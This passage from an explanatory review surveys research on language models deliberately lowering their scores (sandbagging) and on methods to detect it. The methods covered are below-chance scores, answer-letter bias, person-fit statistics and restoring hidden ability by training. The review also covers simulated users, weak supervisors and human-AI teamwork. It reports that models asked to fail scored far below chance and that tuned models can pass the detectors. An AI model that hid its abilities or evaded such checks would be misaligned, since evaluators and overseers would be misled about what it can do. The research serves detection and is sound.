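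The other two methods were no better. Raising the sampling temperature lowered accuracy by at most about 13 points. Adding noise to the weights changed accuracy by less than a point until there was enough noise to make the model suddenly collapse. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for scoring near a requested level, but its accuracy moved by only one or two points.

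Even the add-on does not control skill reliably across tasks. On tool use, it missed its targets by an average of seven points. Gan and colleagues also took the setting that gave 60% on the reasoning questions and used it on two public benchmarks, where the model scored 17 and 11 points too high.

### Which questions the throttled model fails

Gan and colleagues next set the multiplier so that the 4-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter one. They divided the reasoning questions into thirds by difficulty, leaving out questions that all or none of the models in their sample had solved, because they could not rank them.

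| Model | All questions | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, unthrottled | 88.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, throttled | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

The throttled model got more of the easy questions wrong than the small model did, but solved nearly three times as many of the hard ones. Its errors were not completely random. The correlation between difficulty and correct answers was −0.35 for the throttled model, −0.27 when the researchers turned right answers into wrong ones at random, and −0.60 for the small model.

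The true gap may be smaller than it looks. Gan and colleagues estimated difficulty from the answers of only six models, each run at two temperatures, and the small model was one of the six. The questions it failed were therefore more likely to count as hard, which would steepen its profile. Estimating difficulty from other models would make the test fairer.

The wrong answers were more revealing. At the matched score, 46% of the throttled model's errors were on one answer letter, D, while the small model's most common letter accounted for 27–28% of its errors. The bias grew as the researchers raised the multiplier, with D accounting for 74% of errors at 50% accuracy and up to 97% at the lowest scores. None of the six models used to estimate difficulty had more than 30% of its errors on one letter at either temperature.

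The throttled model was right on 23.7% of the questions, the same score it would have gotten by always answering D, so the score measured almost nothing about its reasoning. The choice of D also didn't depend on the content of the options. When Gan and colleagues shuffled the options but left the letters in place, a model throttled only moderately still chose D for 66.5% of the questions.

Just before a language model answers, it has a number for each possible letter, and it picks the letter with the highest number. A moderate setting of the add-on raised the number for D by an average of 1.14 and moved the others by at most 0.4. This changed the answer mainly where the top two numbers had been close. When the researchers measured the average shift on half the questions and corrected for it on the other half, the model regained 52% of its lost accuracy, so it could evidently still work out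 many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

The small model whose answers were used for training had chosen all four letters about equally, so the bias did not come from those answers. Gan and colleagues suggest that favouring one letter is the easiest way to lower a score with a small change in the weights. The same training pushed two Llama models towards A instead of D.

### Where the errors looked natural

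Two results from the same study suggest the opposite. In the first, two people sorted 740 of the models' solutions by type of error without knowing which model had written each one. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. On the reasoning questions, they attributed 16% of the throttled model's errors to computation, 40% to method and 42% to comprehension. For the small model, the figures were 18%, 41% and 40%.

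Gan and colleagues measure such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the reasoning questions, it was 0.00. To check that the categories can reveal a difference, they report 0.21 for a deliberately sabotaged model, but that figure covers all the solutions together. On the reasoning questions alone, even the sabotaged model reached only 0.02, so the 0.00 may mostly mean that the categories are too broad.

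The second result concerns tool use, where a model writes out the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The throttled and the small model failed in much the same way, with a divergence of 0.09. Of the throttled model's argument errors, 95% were wrong values and 5% were missing ones, compared with 89% and 11% for the small model. The throttled model's failures also followed difficulty more closely than they did on the reasoning questions. Its performance may have declined more naturally because this format has no answer letter to fall back on.

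Both results come from Qwen models. A repeat of the tool-use test with Llama models was inconclusive because the small Llama model completed only 5% of the tasks, too few for a useful comparison.

### A beginner who gets things wrong

Gan and colleagues reduced GPT-5.6's accuracy from 96.8% to 32.0% by telling it to answer as a beginner student who frequently gets things wrong, and to include the mistakes such a beginner would make. Telling it to imitate a small, weak language model, or to answer on first instinct, left its accuracy at 97.6%.

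This seems to contradict the finding of Li and colleagues that student roles barely change a model's accuracy. Cacioli also found little effect from asking three small models to answer as a struggling undergraduate. Each model's accuracy, averaged over four subjects, changed by two points or less, and one model improved. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since the beginner prompt explicitly asked for mistakes and Li and colleagues' prompts did not. The model matters too, since the same beginner prompt lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score only from 90.2% to 83.5%.

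Gan and colleagues describe GPT-5.6's drop as natural-looking because its 250 answers were spread over all four letters, with 65 on A, 73 on B, 50 on C and 62 on D. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would also use all four letters and would score 25%, not far below GPT-5.6's 32%. The researchers do not report whether GPT-5.6 still answered the easy questions correctly and missed the hard ones, as a real beginner would. The drop does show that checking for a favourite letter is not enough to recognise a lowered score.

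### Scoring worse than a guesser

Forensic psychologists have a similar problem with malingerers, people who fake an illness or disability. One detection method relies on the fact that a person has to know the right answers to avoid them consistently.

*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who claimed he could not add single digits. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. Over more than ten trials, with the position and number of the coins varied, the suspect chose the wrong set every time. Someone guessing would have an even chance on each trial and would miss ten in a row with a probability of (1/2)^10, about 0.1%. The suspect must have been adding up the coins to be wrong so reliably.

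The same reasoning works for longer tests with more options. If a guesser answers *n* questions and has a chance *p* of getting each one right, then

expected number correct = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below that average, and a guesser would score 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 tests. A score that low therefore suggests that the test-taker recognised right answers and avoided them.

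A score below chance can reveal deliberate failure only if the test is long enough. A guesser will get all of ten four-option questions wrong about 6% of the time, so even a score of zero is weak evidence that the failure was deliberate. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which applies this method to hearing tests, recommends choosing the number of trials and options so that a score can fall clearly below chance.

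*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies of people, two-option tests identified 40–60% of malingerers and correctly cleared about 95% of genuine cases. About 40% of the participants told to malinger said they had picked wrong answers. Another 45–50% had mixed right and wrong answers, which left their scores near chance.

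Malingerers also misjudge what an impaired person can do. Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster that used 100 puzzles. Honest test-takers did gradually worse as the puzzles became harder. Malingerers scored below chance on the easy puzzles and closer to chance on the hard ones.

The Test of Memory Malingering makes use of this misjudgement. The person sees 50 line drawings, then picks out the one they saw from each of 50 pairs. Guessing would give a score of about 25, so a score well below that suggests the person is deliberately avoiding the right answers. But according to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, an examiner should become suspicious at 45 or below on the second attempt, because the task is much easier than it looks, even for impaired people.

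Gan and colleagues adapted the below-chance test to models that may favour one answer letter. If D is the right answer to 23.7% of the questions and every other letter is right more often, a model that always answers D will score 23.7%. Any other way of choosing letters without regard to the question has an expected score at least that high. A score clearly below 23.7% therefore shows that the model could identify right answers and was avoiding them.

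Claude and Gemini each scored 1.2%, getting only three of 250 questions right. That is far below what blind guessing would give, so no genuinely weaker model would score that low. When Claude was asked for 40% of its normal score, it got 22.4%, which is close enough to chance that blind guessing could easily have produced it.

### Small models that fall back on a letter

The test did not work on small models. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters 500 questions in each of four subjects. Every question had ten options, so guessing would give a score of 10%. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately and to act like a much weaker model. If they had done this by avoiding right answers, they would have scored below 10%.

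None of the 12 combinations of model and subject did. The lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and repeated their earlier answers on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did score lower, but in much the same way as the throttled model in the later study by Gan and colleagues. It answered E or F, the two middle letters, 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 points after it was told to do badly.

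Qwen and Phi were able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4% and Phi's as low as 3.0%. But an instruction to underperform does not specify a method, and a model can comply by answering carelessly. Gan and colleagues gave Claude a much more specific request, to get 80% of the questions wrong, and Claude is a far more capable model. Either difference could explain why the below-chance test worked on Claude but not on Qwen and Phi.

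Llama's preference for the middle letters might have come from how the questions were written, for instance if the most tempting wrong answers were often at E. Cacioli therefore rotated each question's options by a random number of places. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after. It answered correctly on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was now E, and on 4.3% of those whose correct answer was now A.

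The model favoured the middle letters overall, but the content of the questions still affected which letter it gave to each. It gave the same letter before and after the change for only 37.3% of the questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of a purely positional rule.

In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli compared six ways of asking for a bad result, using 2,000 questions and two Llama models. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, and its last column shows how much the model's accuracy still depended on whether it could answer a question when it tried. A value near 0 means that accuracy did not depend on this, and a strongly negative value means that the model still missed the questions it found hard.

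| Instruction | Accuracy | Share of the most common letter | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% | 14.4% | – |
| Vague request to do badly | 29.9% | 23.2% | −0.57 |
| Deliberately underperform | 21.7% | 49.6% | −0.37 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 53.3% | −0.18 |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% | 32.7% | −0.12 |
| Find the likely answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 99.9% | 0.07 |
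| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9% | 35.5% | −0.17 |

The most precise instruction was to find the right answer and then choose another. Given this instruction, the model chose the letter I almost every time, just as it did when Cacioli showed it no question. Its score of 9.9% is what chance would give, so the below-chance test would not have detected that the score was deliberately lowered, but a simple count of the letters chosen would have.

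When told to underperform or to imitate a less capable model, Llama favoured one answer letter but remained somewhat sensitive to difficulty. The throttled Qwen model also showed both signs, so they can occur together. An evaluator would lose information about what the model can do by discarding every result with a favourite letter, but might accept a distorted score by looking only at difficulty.

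Cacioli tested only small models and explicit instructions to do badly. A more capable model may lower its score without favoring any answer letter, as GPT-5.6 did when it played the role of a beginner. The check may therefore work best on less capable models, which evaluators have less reason to worry about.

### Improbable patterns of answers

Person-fit statistics look at the whole pattern of right and wrong answers instead of a single symptom. One of them, l_z, measures how well the answers fit the probabilities that item response theory gives for a test-taker of the same ability:

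l = Σ log(probability of the answer actually given)

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

The sum runs over all the questions, and "answer" here means only right or wrong. A strongly negative l_z indicates an improbable pattern.

Suppose a model of average ability has an 88% chance of answering each of two easy questions correctly and a 12% chance on each of two hard ones. l_z is 0.7 if it gets only the easy ones right and −5.4 if it gets only the hard ones right. The score is two out of four in both cases, but the first pattern is about 3,000 times as probable as the second.

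Which questions a model gets right can also change the estimate of its ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that both answered 83.3% of the questions correctly. One did better on the harder questions, which separated strong from weak models more sharply, and received an ability estimate of 1.2, while the other received 0.6. A model that deliberately misses easy questions may therefore receive a higher ability estimate than its raw score suggests.

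In their August 2026 study of 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used person-fit to look for sandbagging. They took 196 harmful requests from one of their safety benchmarks and told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They called this uniform sandbagging when a model received the instruction for every request, and selective sandbagging when it received the instruction only for the kind of harm it handled worst or only when a certain phrase appeared.

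The researchers flagged a model when its l_z was lower than that of 90% of the models tested normally, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 10%. This check does not require the auditor to know how the suspect model usually behaves. They also ran a second check that does, because it compares an estimate of the model's ability from 40 items with an earlier estimate.

Person-fit detected at least 80% of selective sandbagging under every wording of the instruction, and 90–97% on average. It detected only 35% of uniform sandbagging, and no more than 20% under two of the three wordings. A model that becomes more cautious about everything produces the normal pattern of a more cautious model, so nothing in its answers is improbable.

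The comparison with past ability fills this gap. Uniform sandbagging moved the ability estimate by a median of 1.69 units, versus 0.24 to 0.35 for selective sandbagging, and this comparison caught 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two methods detected 94–97% of all sandbagging.

These figures do not carry over directly to tests of skill. "Ability" in this experiment is mostly a tendency to refuse, and the instructions made the models look safer than normal, not less capable. A model hiding a skill would have to get questions wrong, which may produce a different response pattern. Person-fit should be sensitive to the flattened difficulty profile that Gan and colleagues found, but neither study tested this.

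False alarms are another problem. If 5 out of 100 models sandbag selectively, an auditor using a test with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate can expect to flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten honest models. Since most of the flagged models would be honest, a flag is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that a model is sandbagging.

The statistic may also wrongly flag honest models more often when they are weak. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a similar statistic to language models answering medical exam questions and found improbable patterns disproportionately often among the weakest. Some of these models answered hard questions correctly, which did not fit the rest of their results. The statistic therefore seems least reliable for low-scoring models, which are the ones an evaluator is most likely to check for sandbagging.

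Comparing a model with its past ability works only if the evaluator has an earlier result they can trust. A new model has no earlier results, and a model that has always sandbagged will show no drop from its earlier scores.

### What an error pattern can show

An unusual pattern of errors is good evidence that a score does not measure ability alone, but it does not establish an intent to deceive. Gan and colleagues' throttled model favoured option D because of a change to its weights, and a weak model can also produce improbable results. A score far below chance is stronger evidence because it shows that the model could identify many of the correct answers, but it does not show why the model avoided them.

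A natural pattern, however, does not show that the weakness is real. The throttled model's tool-use errors looked natural even though it could do the tasks, and most uniform sandbagging passed the person-fit test. Taylor and colleagues found that a model adjusted against such tests can pass them. Examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers is promising but not yet dependable. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), such detectors vary from model to model and often fail on types of deception they were not built for.

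An evaluator can also try to draw out the hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues built models whose full ability they could confirm separately, and found that training on a single correct example of the task restored the performance of every sandbagging model. Models that sandbag without having been made to might respond less to this training. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards proves that a model can do better, but not that its earlier score was deliberately lowered.

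## Models as stand-ins for people and as working partners

Researchers and developers also use models in place of people, for example to test an assistant without recruiting volunteers. If the model makes different mistakes from the people it represents, the test can be misleading even when the model's average score matches theirs. The mismatch also matters when a strong system works with a weaker person, because the system has to allow for that person's mistakes.

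### Simulated users

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant. Most developers simply tell an existing assistant to play a user, much as the studies of simulated students told models to play pupils. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that assistants are poor at this role. They measured how well different models predicted the messages that real people had sent to chatbots, using perplexity:

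perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | preceding text))

The sum runs over all N tokens in the messages, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens each time.

The researchers also trained their own simulators, called UserLM, on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. UserLM learned to write the user's messages rather than the assistant's replies. It received the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted, and it also learned when to end the conversation. The table shows each model's perplexity when given the summary. PRISM is a collection of conversations that UserLM did not train on.

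| Model | Other ChatGPT conversations | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, before assistant training | 29.1 | 53.5 |
| Llama 8B, before assistant training | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| Llama 1B assistant | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 8B assistant | 21.4 | 36.3 |
| UserLM 1B | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| UserLM 8B | 4.3 | 7.4 |

The larger Llama assistant predicted users' messages worse than the smaller one. Naous and colleagues summarise this as better assistants making worse simulators, but their data support only a weaker claim. They compared only two pairs of assistants, and the two Llama models come from different releases. The larger Llama was also usually worse before assistant training, and that training improved both models' predictions. In six tests of behaviour, the larger model of each pair did better on three and worse on three, though some differences were tiny.

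One result does point to assistant training as a cause. The larger user simulator was better when the researchers built it from a base Llama model, but worse when they started from the finished assistant, with a perplexity of 27.3 against 18.5 for the smaller one. This suggests that making a model a stronger assistant does not reliably make it a better simulator.

In one behaviour test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks for help. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, offered an answer 61% of the time, as if it were the assistant again. UserLM 8B did so 6% of the time. Assistants prompted to play the user also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had.

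Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 coding and maths tasks to GPT-4o. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57.4% when UserLM 8B did. UserLM phrased its requests less directly and varied more in how quickly it gave the details of the task. It also added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands.

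A test with overly cooperative users could therefore make an assistant look considerably better than it is. But no people attempted the same 65 tasks, so the lower figure may not be closer to what real users would experience. UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. Some of this gap may be realistic, since people leave things out, and some may come from the limits of a small model.

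### Deciding whether to rely on an AI

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, made the missing comparison for a narrower task. They tried to replicate part of Rel-A.I., a 2025 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, with models in place of its participants. In that part of the study, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look the question up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics and law.

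The next table shows how often people chose to rely on the AI, averaged over the subjects, and the average probability that four models assigned to relying on it.

| | "I'm certain it's" | "I think it's" | "I'm not sure it's" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen 72B | 35% | 22% | under 1% |
| Qwen 32B | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 12% | 7% | 1% |

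(The column headings are examples. The human study used several phrases of each kind.)

Like people, every model relied more on an AI that sounded more certain. The three larger models also ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording much as people did, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But the models did not match how often people relied on the AI. Even the closest, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Going from unsure to certain wording raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by only 32.

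The models also exaggerated differences between subjects. People relied on confident answers almost as often in law (83%) as in mathematics (90%), while Qwen 72B's figures were 2% and 55%. All four models predicted the differences between subjects less accurately than someone who assumed there were none.

Changing the prompt did not fix this. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, used the AI's answer 77% of the time even when the AI was unsure. Wang and Hu gave it personas that differed in how much trivia they knew and how often they checked answers. The personas reduced its average error in the rates from 38 points to 20, but raised its error in the differences between subjects from 10 to 17.

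The human results are uncertain because there were only 50 participants and Wang and Hu had to guess which wording went with which question. They did not test any leading models, so a newer one might do better. For the models they did test, a simulated study could help researchers choose which wording to try on people, but could not show how many people that wording would mislead.

### Weak models as stand-in supervisors

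Developers train assistants partly on human judgements of which answers are good. This becomes difficult if a model's work is too complicated for people to judge. Since no model in 2023 was superhuman at everything, OpenAI researchers studied the problem with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, followed these steps:

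1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one had closed:

performance gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

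If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 30 points in the gap, or 0.5. GPT-4 recovered roughly this share when it learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Changing the training to reward GPT-4 for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor, raised the share to nearly 0.8. The strong model recovered much less of the gap when it learned to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

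A strong model can do better than its supervisor because it already knows a lot about the task and does not copy every mistake. Which mistakes it copies depends on their kind, and Burns and colleagues warned that weak models may make different kinds from people. A future model will probably know human behaviour very well, which would make a human supervisor's errors easy to imitate. In the experiments, GPT-4 may not have known how to imitate a small model's errors, so the results may have been too optimistic. The researchers proposed checking this by having third-grade children provide the labels.

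Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this concern for simple learners. Suppose a student can learn only straight lines. One supervisor's labels are always 2 too high, and another's are too high by 2 half the time and too low by 2 otherwise, with no pattern. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first supervisor's student learns a line that is 2 too high, while the second supervisor's errors cancel out and leave almost no trace. For learners of this kind,

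student's error = A + inherited error

where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that fits a pattern the student can learn. In an example by Li and Cai, supervisors with the same average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

A weak model could therefore be just as accurate as a person and still be a misleading substitute, if the student filters out the model's mistakes but would learn the person's. The proof assumes that the learner's predictions change in proportion to the labels it is trained on, which is not true of a language model in ordinary training. But Li and Cai cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which the gains also depended on more than the supervisor's accuracy.

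Some newer methods are even harder to apply to people. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak model's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the strong model only on those. Human supervisors don't have activations that the method can read.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, directly compared people and weaker models as judges in debate. In this proposed method of supervision, two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

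People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterward. Hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer did not help them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. Weighted voting among several judges also helped people, but no form of group decision significantly improved the models' accuracy.

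A researcher who had used only Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge might have concluded that debate does not work. But these two models were weaker only than the debaters. They were far more accurate than the people before the debate began, so they had less to gain. The study shows that results from such judges don't transfer reliably to people, but it doesn't show how a model with the same initial accuracy as people would respond.

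### When a partner makes a mistake

A program that plays against people does not need to predict their mistakes, because those mistakes can only help it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this changes when the program and the person are on the same side. In their competitive example, the program picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the person errs. In the cooperative version, it picks the option that would earn the team 8 points if the person played perfectly, but the person errs and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

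They tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it, as many times as they can. Some programs learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other programs. Another learned by playing with a model that the researchers had trained to imitate people's recorded games.

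The self-taught programs scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with simulated human partners. In a study with 60 real people, the program that had trained with the human model did better than the self-taught ones in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some cases, it did better with a human partner than two people did together.

The self-taught programs had rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the other. In another, they would walk in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller with real people than in simulation.

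The human model was crude and behaved more randomly than a self-taught program, so it may have helped simply by exposing its partner to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a varied group of programs had not solved the problem. But in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program that had practised many ways of dividing the work scored higher with 25 people than an expert human partner did. Variety may therefore replace some of the human data if it includes people's habits.

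Training with a range of other programs does not always prepare a program to work with people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a game in which a person wants to make tomato soup, but a program trained this way adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The person was not playing badly, but had a preference that the program was not prepared for.

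### Chess partners for a weaker player

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied the same problem in chess, where they could measure exactly how much strength a good partner gives up. Each team had a strong and a weak player, and they used two team games:

- In Stochastic Tag Team, a coin flip before each move decides which of the two partners will make it. They cannot consult each other.
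- In Hand and Brain, a variant that people also play, the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it.

In the main experiments, the weak partner was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. The standard strong partner was Leela, at a superhuman rating of roughly 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to it:

- Tree adds a search to Maia. It looks ahead using Maia's own predictions, so it expects the kind of moves its partner will make.
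- Expector considers the four possible results of the next two coin flips, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In Hand and Brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- Attuned starts as a copy of Leela and receives further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

Each alternative then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the scores, with a draw counting as half a win, so 50% would mean the teams were equally good. The last column shows how the strong partners did against Leela in ordinary chess.

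| Strong partner | Tag Team | Hand and Brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | about 56% | 4.5–12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Tree lost almost every ordinary game against Leela, but Tree's team beat Leela's team in both variants. The successful partners combined a search or a strong engine with a prediction of what Maia would do. Tree's weakness does not explain its success as a partner, since a second Maia in the strong role lost heavily.

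Expector's own moves in Tag Team were slightly worse than Leela's. They lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, against 1.16 for Leela. But the Maia on Expector's team lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team, which more than made up for Expector's weaker moves.

Part of this gain came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version of Expector that only tried to trick the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own scored 57.0%. Helping alone was enough to beat Leela's team, but the full 66.5% overstates how helpful Expector was as a partner.

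Hand and Brain also shows how often the weaker partner misunderstands the stronger one. When Leela named a piece, Maia played a different move from the one Leela had in mind 36% of the time, compared with 24% when Tree named the piece. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has similarly described deliberately choosing a slightly worse move that suits a weaker partner.

Hamade and colleagues also tested whether matching a partner's strength is enough. They throttled Stockfish until it played at about Maia's level, then swapped the two as weak partners in Tag Team. The next table shows Expector's scores.

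| Expector prepared for | Playing with Maia | Playing with throttled Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 66.5% | 44.0% |
| Throttled Stockfish | 43.5% | 55.0% |

Expector beat Leela's team when paired with the partner it had prepared for, and lost when paired with a different but equally strong partner. This is direct evidence that matching a player's score is not enough to stand in for that player in practice. A developer who used a throttled engine to prepare a chess partner for beginners could end up with a worse partner for them than ordinary Leela.

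Smaller differences between partners mattered less. Expector, guided by a general Maia, also played with models of 23 individual people, and its team did significantly better than Leela's with 18 of them. Programs prepared for a 1900-rated Maia still won with the 1100-rated one, but programs prepared for the 1100-rated Maia did not always win with the 1900-rated one, perhaps because traps that had worked on the weaker Maia failed against the stronger one. All these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work.

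An assistant can therefore suit a weaker person while keeping its full ability to calculate, as long as it can also predict what the person will do next and how they might misread its advice, and then choose actions that the person can follow up.

### Assistants trained with simulated users

Language assistants can also learn by practising with a simulated partner, and the Overcooked and chess results suggest that they will learn more from a realistic one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained several copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. Other models scored the conversations, and each copy learned from the scores.

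One simulator was a language model told to play a user. A second started each conversation with a real person's first message, and a third also received a description of a personality, such as an impatient one. The most realistic simulator was trained on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, much as UserLM was.

In the study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They chatted with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The table also includes results from WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, where models judged the replies. Both columns show how often the trained assistant beat the original one.

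| Simulator used in training | WildBench | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played user with a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-played user with a personality | 61.3% | – |
| Simulator trained on real messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In tests with real people, training with the role-played user made no detectable difference, while training with the realistic simulator improved the assistant. The simulator-trained assistant also beat the one trained with the role-played user 57.3% of the time. The improvement over the original assistant was modest, since people still preferred the original's reply in about two of every five comparisons.

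Training with a role-played user raised the assistant's average score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the realistic simulator, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while one trained with the realistic simulator scored 82.5. The role-played user was probably so clear and cooperative that the assistant never learned to handle vague or changing requests. The self-taught cooks had a similar problem when paired with people.

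A larger model did not make role-playing significantly more useful. When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model playing a user with a personality with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, the assistant's WildBench result rose from 61.3% to 63.3%, which could be chance. The same increase in size raised the result for the simulator trained on real messages from 68.4% to 75.0%. This suggests that greater general ability does little for a role-played user. It is better evidence than the perplexity comparison by Naous and colleagues because it measures the effect on the assistant that developers want to improve.

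The benefits may not extend to every kind of task. On WildBench, the realistic simulator helped most with creative writing, role-playing and editing, and made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. The human study covered only writing, with a small assistant model. It also did not sort participants by skill, so it cannot show whether the less skilled ones benefited more.
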